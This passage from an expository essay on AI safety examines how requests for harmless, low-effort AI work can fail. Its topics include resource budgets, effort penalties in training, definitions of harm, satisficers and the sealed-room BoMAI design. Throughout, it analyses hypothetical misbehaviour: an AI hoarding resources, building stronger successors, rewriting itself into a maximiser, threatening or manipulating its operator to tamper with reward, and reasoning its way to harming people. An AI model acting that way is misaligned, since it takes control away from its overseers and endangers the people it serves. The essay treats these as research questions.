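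*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) measures both the steps on the longest path and the total work across all sub-agents. Training rewards only the final result, and the two measures describe what the agents learned. Comparing them shows whether a faster answer came from dividing the work better or from doing more of it.

### A fixed budget

Minimising resources also sets no upper limit on how much a task may use. If a landslide buries the street corner, the plan that restores the light with the fewest resources may still involve moving a hillside, and "as costlessly as possible" includes no point at which the system should give up. The lamp's objective avoids this only because it fixes the value of the light at 100 points.

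A *resource budget* is a fixed upper limit on the resources a system may use. One proposal would allow an AI to use up no more than 10 kilograms of matter and 10 megajoules of energy, no human lives, and nothing with a market value above $1,000. If no plan fits within those limits, the system should leave the task undone. The requester therefore decides in advance how much resource use would make the task not worth completing.

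The limits have to suit the task. Ten megajoules, or about 2.8 kilowatt-hours, runs a 100-watt lamp for only 28 hours. Lighting the corner for 12 hours a night over five years takes about 7,900 megajoules. A budget of 8,000 megajoules would cover that and still be far too small for a plan to control the world's power stations.

A budget leaves room for careful work. Under a $1,000 limit, the system gains nothing by skipping a $40 test. It may have a reason to spend all $1,000 if each extra dollar makes success slightly more likely. That can be wasteful, but the owner has agreed to the amount. The owner could also add a small penalty for each dollar spent within the budget, so that the system saves money when it can do so without giving up much.

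Like G, a budget works only if it counts the right things. Its limits on matter and energy restrict only what the system uses directly. A laptop drawing 50 watts can run for about 55 hours on 10 megajoules, and in that time the system could send many messages persuading other people to spend their own money. It might also use up something nobody thought to list. Corporations also find gaps in rules, but they usually act slowly enough for people to notice and respond.

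Restricting what a system can do is often more reliable than listing what it may use up. A chip-design program can change the widths of transistors but cannot reprogram the factory, because it has no access to the factory's controls. An agent that can send any message to anyone has far fewer such restrictions. Software outside the agent can still enforce a spending limit, but only on payments that pass through it.

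### A lazy system with a hard-working assistant

Effort is another resource that a system could minimise. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that making an AI lazy would not be enough to make it safe, even though people who dislike work rarely try to conquer the world. It imagines a very lazy person who sees a reasonable chance of creating a servant to do all their work for them from then on. This person would have a strong reason to create the servant, even if the servant never rests.

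This argument assumes that the system counts its own effort but not the servant's, that it can create a harder-working system with less effort than doing the task itself, and that nothing else in its objective counts heavily enough against having such a servant around. If all this is true, a lazy system could have much the same effect on the world as a tireless one.

Suppose doing the job takes 100 units of effort, while creating a servant takes 5 and the servant expends 10,000. A system that minimises only its own effort creates the servant. If the designer also counts the servant's effort at 1% of the ordinary rate, the total for delegating is 5 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 105 units, so the system does the work itself. Giving delegated effort even a small weight can reverse the decision, provided that the system cannot hide that effort.

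The argument is also weaker if the ordinary plan uses few resources. If copying the website's orders and restoring the backup takes only 3 units, creating a servant that takes 5 makes no sense. Creating one makes more sense if the system expects many similar jobs and takes them into account, since it only has to create the servant once. It also makes more sense if starting a servant takes a single message, as it does for many present-day agents.

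Yudkowsky and Soares give a version of this argument that doesn't require the system to be averse to effort. A system that simply does whatever gets the job done and then stops could still find building a harder-working mind about as easy as doing the job, and would have no reason not to build one. *Can we just make it lazy?*, a shorter supplement to the same book, adds that the system might "cure" its own laziness if there were a sufficiently lazy way to do so. Satisficers, which accept any plan that scores above a threshold, could turn into maximisers this way. But if the system is merely indifferent, the argument shows only that it might build such a mind. A small penalty on delegation, or a slight preference for familiar methods, could be enough to make it do the job itself.

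Today, delegation usually raises the total cost. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single coding agent with one that could delegate to as many as 20 sub-agents at once. The agents had to build whole programs or libraries in 60 tasks, 30 drawn at random from each of two benchmarks. Delegation raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. At equal cost, the single agent did at least as well.

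The sub-agents helped more on hard tasks. On one, rebuilding a database tool, a single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after passing 47% of the tests, and adding sub-agents raised this to 77%. But telling the single agent to first examine the original program raised it to 75%, at a fraction of the cost of delegating. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, a single agent passed 88% and sub-agents added only 2 percentage points. These results support the replies about pricing and cheap ordinary plans, at least for current agents. They have limited relevance to Yudkowsky and Soares's case, because these sub-agents ran the same model as the main agent, whereas the lazy system in that case might be able to build a much better worker than itself.

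Yudkowsky and Soares also consider training a system to be lazy by penalising it for doing too much. They expect this to be a "surface patch" that would not survive once the system became superintelligent. In their view, a tendency to push the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than a tendency to push a little, not too hard, and without building anything that pushes harder. They give this as their underlying reason and describe the lazy person as a simplified analogy for it. This claim is difficult to test on existing models, and in the supplement they appeal to a recurring lesson from past research without describing any experiment.

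They also guess that AI companies would not pay for such training, because persistent agents are more profitable. Companies do now penalise some kinds of effort to cut running costs, but this encourages a much weaker form of laziness, since the developers want the same result with fewer tokens.

### What happens when training puts a price on effort

In most of these experiments the training software can count every token or tool call, so they mainly show what happens when the meter works. The simplest method subtracts a fixed price per token from the reward. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) writes this as

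J(L) = Acc(L) − λL,

where L is the length of the response, Acc(L) is the accuracy at that length and λ is the price of a token. The best length is the point at which one more token adds exactly λ to accuracy. If accuracy is still rising there, the model stops before reaching its best performance.

For example, suppose accuracy is 0.9 − 0.5e^(−L/1000), so that it approaches 90% as responses get longer. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the best length is about 1,609 tokens. A model that optimises this objective correctly therefore reaches only 80% accuracy, 10 percentage points below the limit. The paper recommends rewarding length early in training and penalising it only once accuracy has levelled off.

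*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) warns that accuracy can also fall more suddenly, collapsing once answers become shorter than a model needs. It instead proposes a penalty that is more lenient on long answers, which leaves room for reasoning about difficult questions. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey of such methods, describes another approach in which the prompt specifies how many tokens to think for and the reward encourages a response that meets this target.

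*DLER* (2025) argues that the accuracy losses come from poor training methods, and that developers don't need a more sophisticated penalty. The NVIDIA researchers simply cut off responses at a maximum length, which is a budget, and changed how training normalised rewards and sampled examples. Output became more than 70% shorter, and accuracy was higher than with any of the earlier methods they compared. This is good evidence that large savings can be compatible with accuracy, at least when the original responses contain a lot of unnecessary text.

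But a strict limit can have lasting effects. Moonshot's developers found that models trained under rigid budgets often failed to use extra tokens when they later had them, and cut their reasoning short on hard problems. Their solution, Toggle, alternates between training with and without a token budget. The developers set the budget from the lengths of correct responses and, even in the budget phase, apply it only to problems that the model already solves often enough.

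With Toggle, output fell by 25 to 30% with almost no effect on performance, and the model repeated its checks less often. *Kimi K2.5* calls the repeated checks redundant. They may well have been redundant on the benchmarks, but a benchmark average could easily fail to show the loss of a check that catches a rare but serious mistake.

*Translate-R1* (Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that penalising resource use can remove necessary work. The study trained a small language model on 22 languages and let the model call a translation tool. When calls carried no penalty, the model translated almost everything and usually called the tool twice, even when the answer was a number or a single letter. With a fixed penalty per call, it stopped translating in languages it understood poorly.

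Jayarao and colleagues also tested OTC, an existing method that rewards the answer with the fewest tool calls in each group of attempts at a question. In a poorly understood language, the model occasionally guesses correctly without translating. OTC then penalises the correct answers that used the translation tool, and over time the model stops calling it. Changing the size of the penalty didn't fix this, so they applied it only when enough of the attempts without the tool were correct.

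| Task | Flat price per call | OTC | Price only after shown competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, low-resource languages | 48.7 | 50.2 | 74.5 |
| Mathematics, low-resource languages | 51.5 | 42.2 | 61.2 |
| Questions, high-resource languages | 82.0 | 82.7 | 80.7 |

*Scores in percent; a low-resource language is one with little text available for training.*

The conditional penalty kept the full reward of the model with unpenalised calls, at 66% of the cost. It lowered scores by a point or two in languages that the model already knew, which seems acceptable given gains of 10 to 26 points elsewhere. A fixed penalty for every check could do similar damage to the website repair, because lucky guesses about familiar faults would teach the system to skip the diagnosis that an unfamiliar fault requires.

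*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) trains models to call several tools in a row and penalises them for exceeding a budget of calls. Without the penalty, the reward for completing the required steps would encourage extra calls, since each one is another chance to match a step. A task whose reference solution takes four calls has a budget of six, which leaves room for a check or a failed attempt. Setting such a budget requires knowing roughly how much work the task needs. The shop owner has no reference solution for the broken website, and might have to pay for a diagnosis before setting a sensible budget for the repair.

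## What "harmlessly" leaves open: harm compared with what, to whom, and at what risk

The scores for the website repair counted a day of lost orders as one unit of harm, but whether Plan B harms the owner depends on what we compare it with. Suppose the shop will lose $1,500 in sales if the site stays broken until tomorrow, and the orders Plan B erases are worth $1,000. Plan B, which wipes the site and restores the backup, leaves the owner better off than doing nothing. But it leaves the owner roughly $900 worse off than Plan C, which copies the orders first, after allowing for Plan C's extra $40 and 40 minutes. The customers whose orders disappear are worse off on either comparison.

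Both comparisons use the *counterfactual comparative account* of harm, which says that an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, call it the most widely accepted definition. It covers harms that a list of bad outcomes would miss, because harm doesn't always leave people in a bad state. For example, a thief who takes half of a lottery prize harms the winner, even though the winner is still rich.

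### Losses that were coming anyway, and help that never came

Now suppose the system wipes the disk in the office file server this afternoon, but the disk would have failed tonight anyway. By tomorrow the staff are no worse off than they would have been, so the comparative account implies that the system harmed nobody. Philosophers call this problem *pre-emption*. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The heart attack surely harmed him, even though the cannonball would have killed him.

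An optimiser could exploit a harm test that judges actions one at a time. If it starts two scripts that each delete the same files, neither script makes anyone worse off given that the other is running, so both would pass.

The account also seems to count too much as harm. In one example, Batman considers giving Robin golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, when he seems only to have failed to help. Beckers and colleagues point out that our verdict depends on what people can expect. Robin may have a complaint if he has caddied for Batman for years and received new clubs every season. A diner who leaves no tip arguably harms a waiter in the United States, but not in a country where nobody expects one. A capable system can nearly always do more to help someone, so if every failure to help were a harm, it would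 be harming people all the time.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues make the comparison explicit by requiring a *default action*. If Batman's default is to keep his clubs, keeping them does no harm. If a shop clerk's customer has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over. The harm of an action is then the expected value of

max(0, U(outcome under the default) − U(actual outcome)),

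where U measures how good an outcome is for the person. For each way the circumstances might be, we ask what would have happened to the same person under the default. If that would have been better, the difference is the harm. If it would have been worse, the harm is zero and the difference counts as a benefit. For pre-emption, the definition can ignore some effects of the action. If Alice steals Bob's clubs just before Eve would have, we can compare this with a world in which neither of them steals the clubs.

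Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so its recovery rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so its recovery rate is also 0.8, and a system that compares only recovery rates would rank the two treatments equally.

Compared with no treatment, however, Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered without it. The paper assumes that a fatal reaction to the treatment is independent of a patient's ability to survive the disease, so the harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Treatment 2 offsets this harm by saving 40% of patients from the disease, compared with 30% for Treatment 1.

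To make a system prefer Treatment 1, as doctors do, the paper has it maximise

U − λ × harm,

where λ sets how much extra weight harm gets. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ is enough.

Penalising harm differs from making a system averse to risk. Suppose Alice has invested $80, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the clever trade, because the trade leaves the variance unchanged. It shrinks or cancels the investment instead, even though this harms Alice whenever the market does well. An assistant that penalises harm makes the clever trade, but only if the harm weight λ is above about 12. Below that, it takes the much larger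 gamble of multiplying the investment by 20, because the extra $1,900 of expected return outweighs the penalty on an expected harm of about $158.

Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, for any objective that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome, there is some change in the environment after which the best-scoring action can be needlessly harmful. Another action would then be at least as good for the person on average and do less harm. Such objectives include a count of complaints and a score learned from human ratings of outcomes. Retraining the system on the same objective in the new environment doesn't help. The theorem doesn't show how common such changes are. Avoiding the problem also requires a causal model of what would have happened otherwise, which can't be fully learned from any amount of outcome data.

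### A default level of well-being

Beckers and colleagues use a default *utility*, a level of well-being that depends on the context. On their definition, an action harms a person if two conditions hold:

1. The person's actual utility is below the default.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

When testing for causation, we may hold some actual facts fixed while imagining the alternative. The cannonball did not in fact kill Batman. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack harmed him. Robin's default is to have no clubs, and he is no worse off than that, so Batman did not harm him by not giving him any.

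They add a third condition for *strict* harm, that the alternative would not actually have turned out worse for the person. Suppose a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, and its driver, Bob, is hurt. If the only other option was a worse collision, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified. Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he would have steered around the obstacle. If alerting him counts as an option, and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. Applying the definition shows that the dispute is about which options to include, but does not settle it.

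*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) applies its own approach to the two treatments and gets different figures. It takes recovery as the default and compares each treatment with every alternative. Treatment 2 directly causes the death of 20% of patients, so its harm is 20%. Treatment 1 also leaves 20% dead, but Treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of them, so the harm of Treatment 1 is 16%. If everyone were left untreated, half would die, and at least one of the treatments would have saved 92% of those, so the harm is 46%.

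| Option | Recovery rate | Harm, with no treatment as the default action | Harm, with recovery as the default utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |

Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is to give no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. This is a serious problem for a system that only minimises harm, but it matters less for one that maximises U − λ × harm, because giving no treatment scores 0.5 and beats Treatment 2 only when λ is above 3. Richens and colleagues also reply that the default should fit the question. If guidelines require Treatment 1, we should compare a doctor who does nothing with one who gives Treatment 1.

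They offer their own counterexample to the rival definition. A soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried to rescue him, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the rival definition implies that the officer harmed him. But the soldier would have died either way. The definition lets us hold facts fixed, which gives the right answer in the Batman case but seems to give the wrong one here.

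For the manager's request, the choice of default probably matters more than which of these definitions is used. Both definitions require someone to specify a default, and the word "harmlessly" doesn't specify one.

### Small risks to many people

Suppose an action gives each of 5 million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying. Each person's risk is small, but we should expect five deaths. The philosopher Alastair Norcross argued that people's judgements about such cases can be circular. Most people think one death is worse than 5 million moderate headaches. They also think it is fine for 5 million people to drive to the shops for headache tablets, even if each drive carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. But a gas leak that exposes 5 million people to the same risk seems worse than one death.

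Beckers and colleagues think there is no real circle, because people weigh the same probability differently in the two cases. They treat the familiar risk of driving as zero and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of gas. The paper therefore lets a system weight each probability before adding up the harm. In one example, driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that risk. Arriving late counts as a harm of 0.1 and dying as a harm of about a million, so the expected harm per trip is about 1.0 at the limit and 0.6 at the slower speed. Most people still prefer the faster car, and giving tiny probabilities a weight of zero reproduces that preference.

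The idea that very small risks can be ignored seems better as an explanation of how people choose than as advice for a system. One driver can ignore a one-in-a-million risk and will almost certainly be fine, but a manufacturer that sets the speed for 5 million trips is choosing between about five deaths and two or three.

Adding up harm also hides who suffers it. If a policy does one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, the total is the same whether they are chosen at random or all belong to one poor minority. Beckers and colleagues suggest an extra penalty when average harm within a specified group is much higher than in the population, but someone has to list the groups in advance.

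### What "harmlessly" could tell a system to do

A programmer could translate "harmlessly" into at least three instructions: minimise the harm the system causes, minimise all harm in the world, or never exceed a permitted risk of harm. These can lead a powerful optimiser to very different plans, even though a careful technician would behave much the same under any of them.

If the system minimises only the harm it causes, and that harm is measured against doing nothing, then doing nothing gets a perfect score, even though the website stays broken and the patients go untreated. A large enough reward for finishing the job can prevent this, but someone then has to decide how much harm to accept in return for success.

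Minimising all harm removes this excuse for inaction, but also the protection against being harmed for others' benefit. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital with five patients who will die unless each receives a different organ. Billy, who is healthy, walks past. If his default is to stay healthy and theirs is to remain ill, taking his organs harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. A system that minimises the harm it causes therefore leaves him alone, while one that minimises deaths from any cause kills him to save the five patients.

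On a larger scale, the most reliable way to prevent future harm is to stop people from being born. Everyone suffers some harm, and a system that counts only harm ignores the good things in a life. Suppose sterilising the 8 billion people now alive would do each of them 500 units of harm, and an average future person would suffer 50. Preventing all births then minimises total harm if there would otherwise be more than 80 billion future people. The comparative account doesn't protect these future people, since someone who never exists isn't worse off than they would have been. Counting only people alive today would remove the incentive to prevent births, but the system could then bury poison that leaks in 150 years.

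If the objective instead permits risk up to a limit, the system gains nothing from further tests once its plan is within that limit, so it can finish the repair. But if the limit is 1%, the system has no reason to prefer a plan with a 0.1% risk to a slightly faster one with a 0.9% risk. The objective also has to specify what the limit applies to. A limit of one in a million per person would allow the gas leak, and a limit of 0.1% per action would allow 1,000 independent actions with a combined 63% chance of causing harm.

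*Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) explains why a limit of zero on the risk of serious harm fails. Virtually every act carries some such risk, so the system could not act at all. A limit above zero allows it to act, but if every option exceeds the limit, the limit alone gives no reason to choose the least bad one. A system forced to cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction would also need a way to rank those outcomes.

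### How rules against harm could be unsafe

D’Alessandro's main target is the hope that an AI with good moral rules would also be safe. *Deontology* is the family of moral theories on which some kinds of act are wrong for reasons other than their overall consequences. It looks like a promising source of rules for AI because it usually includes strong duties against harming people. Many of its moderate versions hold that the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing a similar benefit. D’Alessandro shows how this asymmetry can lead to the conclusion that having children is wrong:

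1. Having a child creates a person who will experience both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. Harmful acts are wrong unless their benefits are dramatically greater than their harms.
4. The expected benefits to the child are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. Therefore, having children is wrong.

The philosopher David Benatar had defended a similar conclusion partly by arguing that most lives are very bad. This version doesn't depend on that claim, because a life could contain three times as much good as bad and still fail the test in premise 3.

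Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill describe a related argument for paralysis, or doing as little as possible. Everyday actions slightly change when people conceive children, and therefore which children are born. Anyone who drives to the shops is partly a cause of everything that later happens to those children and their descendants, including a great deal of harm. Staying at home only *allows* harm to happen, which many deontologists think is less bad than causing it. Mogensen and MacAskill present the argument as a problem for deontologists and don't recommend paralysis.

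D'Alessandro thinks a system persuaded by these arguments might do more than refuse to help anyone have children, or switch itself off. Those responses would seem to be enough if moral rules are *agent-relative*, as most deontologists think, meaning that each agent should avoid breaking them but need not stop others from doing so. But the system might expect people to use it later to settle other galaxies or create vast numbers of digital minds, and some deontologists accept that an agent should break a rule now to prevent itself from breaking it many more times later. For a system that followed them, painlessly "neutralising" about 10 billion people to avoid helping to create 10²³ would be an easy choice. A system that ruled out violence might still try to persuade people to stop having children, and could be far better at persuasion than any human.

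One reply, based on the comparative account, is to reject premise 2. If harming someone means making them worse off than they would have been, it is hard to see how creating them could harm them, since they would not otherwise have existed. This reply blocks the argument against having children, but it also makes it hard to explain what would be wrong with creating a child whose life is nothing but pain.

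One can also weaken premise 3. If harm counted only twice as much as benefit, an ordinary life might pass the test. D'Alessandro answers that the closer harm and benefit come to equal weight, the more the theory resembles one that maximises good outcomes. In the hospital case, doubling the weight of harm would permit killing Billy, because his death would count as two and save five. Weighting harm ten times as heavily would protect him, but then no one may create a life unless it contains ten times as much good as bad. A separate ban on killing would protect Billy at the lower weight, but it would raise the question of how to treat actions that only risk killing someone.

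D'Alessandro accepts the philosopher Charlotte Unruh's reply to the paralysis argument. She argues that the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it when an action, judged beforehand, doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm. A drive to the shops may change who is born, but it gives no particular person a higher chance of a bad life. Her reply is convincing for the drive but less clearly so for parents, who know that any child they have will suffer some pain.

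The argument is strongest against a system that treats one explicit theory as certain and acts on whatever it implies. When people find that their favourite theory recommends extinction, they usually conclude that something is wrong with the theory. D'Alessandro warns that we can't rely on an AI to do the same. A language model trained on human judgements may well share this habit, but a designer who turned "harmlessly" into a fixed rule would remove it.

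### Avoiding harm and avoiding change

The size of a change does not determine how much harm it does. Deleting one file from a server that holds a million changes very little, but the harm may be serious if it was the only copy of a contract. Moving every file to a better-organised disk changes a great deal and may harm nobody. To distinguish these cases, a system needs information about what people care about.

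Asking an AI for a small effect on the world, instead of a harmless one, is attractive because the AI can measure change with much less knowledge of what harms people. Preventing all future births might be scored as causing very little harm, but it would enormously change how the world would otherwise have gone. A limit on change could rule it out without anyone having to settle whether creating a person can harm them. But the same limit could also rule out curing a disease, which would be an enormous change too. Someone would still have to choose what to measure change against, and a system told to avoid change could even try to hold the world in its present state.

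## Limited goals and limited effort: bounded tasks, satisficers and quantilisers

Harm and change are both hard to measure, so a designer might try limiting the task itself. The office manager could ask for 400 gigabytes of free space instead of as much as possible. Once the space is free, the system seems to have nothing left to do.

Nate Soares of MIRI uses a scene from the film *Fantasia* to explain why an AI with a limited goal might keep working after it seems to have finished. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Suppose the broom runs a program that scores a full cauldron as 1 and anything else as 0. The goal looks limited because extra buckets add nothing to the score once the cauldron is full. But the broom can't be completely sure that the cauldron is full. There might be a slow leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Its expected score is the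 probability of success, so a maximising broom prefers a 99.99% chance to a 99.9% chance and keeps fetching water if it has spare buckets.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar point about a superintelligence told to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it could still assign a small probability to having miscounted or having false memories of the job. It can lower that probability by counting again, and lower it further by building more computers to do the counting. The instruction limits the number of paperclips but not the resources used to check them.

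If success is worth 1,000 points, raising its probability from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 0.9 points to the expected score, and raising it again to 99.999% adds 0.09. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so a maximiser that has no penalty for using resources can always score a little more by continuing. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives a general condition for this. If every result has a slightly better alternative that takes one more erg (a tiny unit of energy), a system that follows those preferences will use all the energy it can get.

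### What happens when effort has a price

As with the street lamp, the calculation changes once extra effort carries a penalty. Suppose success is still worth 1,000 points, and each tenfold cut in the chance of failure deducts 1 point. Raising the chance of success from 99% to 99.9% adds 9 points, so it is worth doing. Raising it to 99.99% adds only 0.9 points, which is less than the penalty, so the maximiser stops at 99.9%. If the penalty were a thousandth of a point, it would stop at 99.9999%. Bostrom's scenario therefore needs a maximiser for which more resources carry almost no penalty.

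People usually stop recounting their paperclips, partly because they have other things to do. A system with several goals would have the same reason to stop, but only if those goals compete for its time and resources. One critic imagines a system that wants a designer suit, a designer bag and an expensive watch. After buying all three, it still can't rule out that they are fakes, and the same planet-sized computer would help it check all three.

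A time limit may do more. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considers a system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. He concludes that it has no reason to hoard resources or invent new technology, because either would only delay the milk. The critic replies that the system could deliver the milk first and then convert the Earth into computers to confirm that it had. "As quickly as possible" doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't restrict what the system does after the job. For a long enough job, gathering resources first can also be the fastest plan, as it was with the extra machines for the website repair. A request for milk within the next ten minutes is safer, because nothing the system does after that can change whether the milk arrived on time.

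The same critic thinks that a repeated goal can be safe too, such as making exactly 10 million paperclips every year. Seizing the Earth to check this year's total might cause a geological disaster or provoke people into fighting back, and either could ruin next year's production. After thousands of recounts, these dangers are more likely than a remaining mistake in the total. That seems right while people have some chance of winning. It is less reassuring about a system that could take control with almost no risk, which is the kind Bostrom has in mind.

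Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, work out when a maximiser can take resources without lowering its utility. They divide the universe into regions and add up the maximiser's utility for the final state of each one. The maximiser is *indifferent* to a region if nothing that happens there changes its utility. A *cheap lunch* is a course of action within a region that produces new resources and returns everything it borrowed. For example, a solar panel eventually generates more energy than was used to make it. They prove that adding a cheap lunch in a region to which the maximiser is indifferent never lowers its utility, provided the rest of the plan doesn't need the borrowed resources. If the new resources make a better plan possible elsewhere, the maximiser has a reason to take them, even if people live in the region.

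The result of every action in this model is certain. A broom that was sure of filling the cauldron with one bucket would gain nothing from a second, which has value only if the broom is uncertain. The model alone therefore doesn't show that limited tasks lead to seizing resources. It also has no penalty for entering a region where people live. Giving that region some value in the objective would help, though Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that this may not be enough to protect it.

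### Systems that settle for good enough

A *satisficer* accepts any plan that scores above a set threshold, so a broom with a threshold of 95% could fill the cauldron once and stop. This seems like a simple way to prevent endless checking.

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) argues that a satisficer may not remain one. A maximiser's decisions produce at least as much expected utility as a satisficer's would in the same position, unless others punish it for being a maximiser. So if a satisficer has a plan that reaches its threshold, it can also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximiser. For a system that can edit its own program, this could be much simpler than carrying out the original plan.

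Armstrong's title overstates his argument. The original plan also meets the threshold, and the rule doesn't rank acceptable plans, so simplicity matters only if something in the system favours simple plans. Several people who replied to Armstrong pointed out that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined until someone specifies how it chooses among acceptable plans. If it considers ordinary plans first and takes the first acceptable one, it will probably pick up a bucket, but if it draws at random from all acceptable plans, it could do almost anything.

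One reply describes a satisficer who has a positive reason to become a maximiser. Sally accepts any option that gives her at least 9 paperclips in expectation. She is about to play a game that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she can refuse them and take 10 instead. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so her expected total is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. If she turns herself into a maximiser before the game, she will refuse the 9, and her expected total becomes 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, which meets her threshold.

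Armstrong liked the example and added a mention of it to his post. But Sally could avoid rewriting herself by choosing a complete strategy before the toss, including refusing the first offer. She would then play this game exactly as a maximiser would, because 9 is the highest possible expected score. A threshold of 8.5 would remove the pressure to rewrite herself. Designers could therefore make a satisficer more stable by setting thresholds that ordinary behaviour easily meets, although the satisficer would still have no reason to reject becoming a maximiser.

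A programmer can also specify in more than one way that nine paperclips are enough. If the threshold applies to the expected number, the system can accept a plan with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the average is 10. Counting only the first nine paperclips in any outcome makes that gamble almost worthless, but a system that maximises the capped count would again keep checking and rechecking. Another suggestion is to give 1 point for any total between 8 and 11 and nothing otherwise, which gives the system a reason not to make paperclips endlessly. Armstrong answers that such a system is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function, so it would still try to be as certain as possible that the total was in the range.

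Putting a threshold on the capped count avoids both faults. A system that accepts any plan expected to earn at least 95% of the nine points rejects the gamble and doesn't need more certainty. Extreme plans can still pass because, as Arbital points out, a plan with a 99.999999% chance of success is also above 95%. Arbital describes satisficing as consistent but not stable, because a satisficer that approves of building another satisficer may also approve of building a maximiser. The small effort of delegating could tip the choice, as it did for the lazy system with a servant.

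Armstrong notes that a system also required to *keep* its expected score above the threshold could do so by blinding itself or switching itself off as soon as it passed the threshold, since no bad news could then lower its estimate.

### Limiting how far ahead a system looks

The deadline for the milk works by making later events irrelevant to the score. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) builds a design around this idea. Its system, BoMAI, can be extremely capable and tries to maximise its reward, but only within the current session, or *episode*.

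BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves and sets any remaining rewards to 0. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then the rewards for that episode are final, so gaining power outside can't increase them. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), an extended version of the BoMAI work, calls a system *unambitious* when affecting the outside world in any particular way would not help it earn reward.

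The system starts without this knowledge, so it compares many possible models of the world and plans using the one it finds most probable. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, mostly when the system expects to learn a lot from watching. These episodes become rarer over time, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the system eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

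They need two substantial assumptions. One is that the possibilities BoMAI starts with include the true description of the world and of the mentor's behaviour. Covering every such possibility takes far more computation than any real machine could do, so nobody can run the algorithm as written.

The other assumption concerns a mistake that BoMAI might make about its reward. It could take the reward to be the number the operator types, or whatever number is stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit all the evidence. But under the second, BoMAI might get more reward by tricking the operator into starting something outside the room that later changes the stored number. Cohen and colleagues therefore assign a lower prior probability to models that need more memory to simulate an episode. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model with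 a dangerous mistake like this needs more memory than the true one, because it has to simulate the outside world as well as the room.

The supporting evidence is that memory use rose with the size of the environment among the better-performing systems on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks. This makes the assumption plausible for ordinary models, but it doesn't test the subtle mistake about the stored reward.

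Under both assumptions, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1 as the memory penalty becomes more severe. The theorem places no limit on how long this takes. For the period before then, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn early on that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knew enough about the world to make elaborate plans.

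They also accept that BoMAI would try to give *convincing* answers, which are correct only if the operator is good at spotting errors. It might even threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gave it a high reward. They reply that BoMAI needs the operator's help to carry out a threat, so the operator can defeat it by doing nothing after leaving the room. That would work against an open threat, but an operator who planned to use BoMAI's answer might do damage without knowing it. In the manager's case, BoMAI couldn't clear the file server itself, but it could write a script for the manager to run later. That script might delete the contracts, even though BoMAI would gain nothing from their loss.

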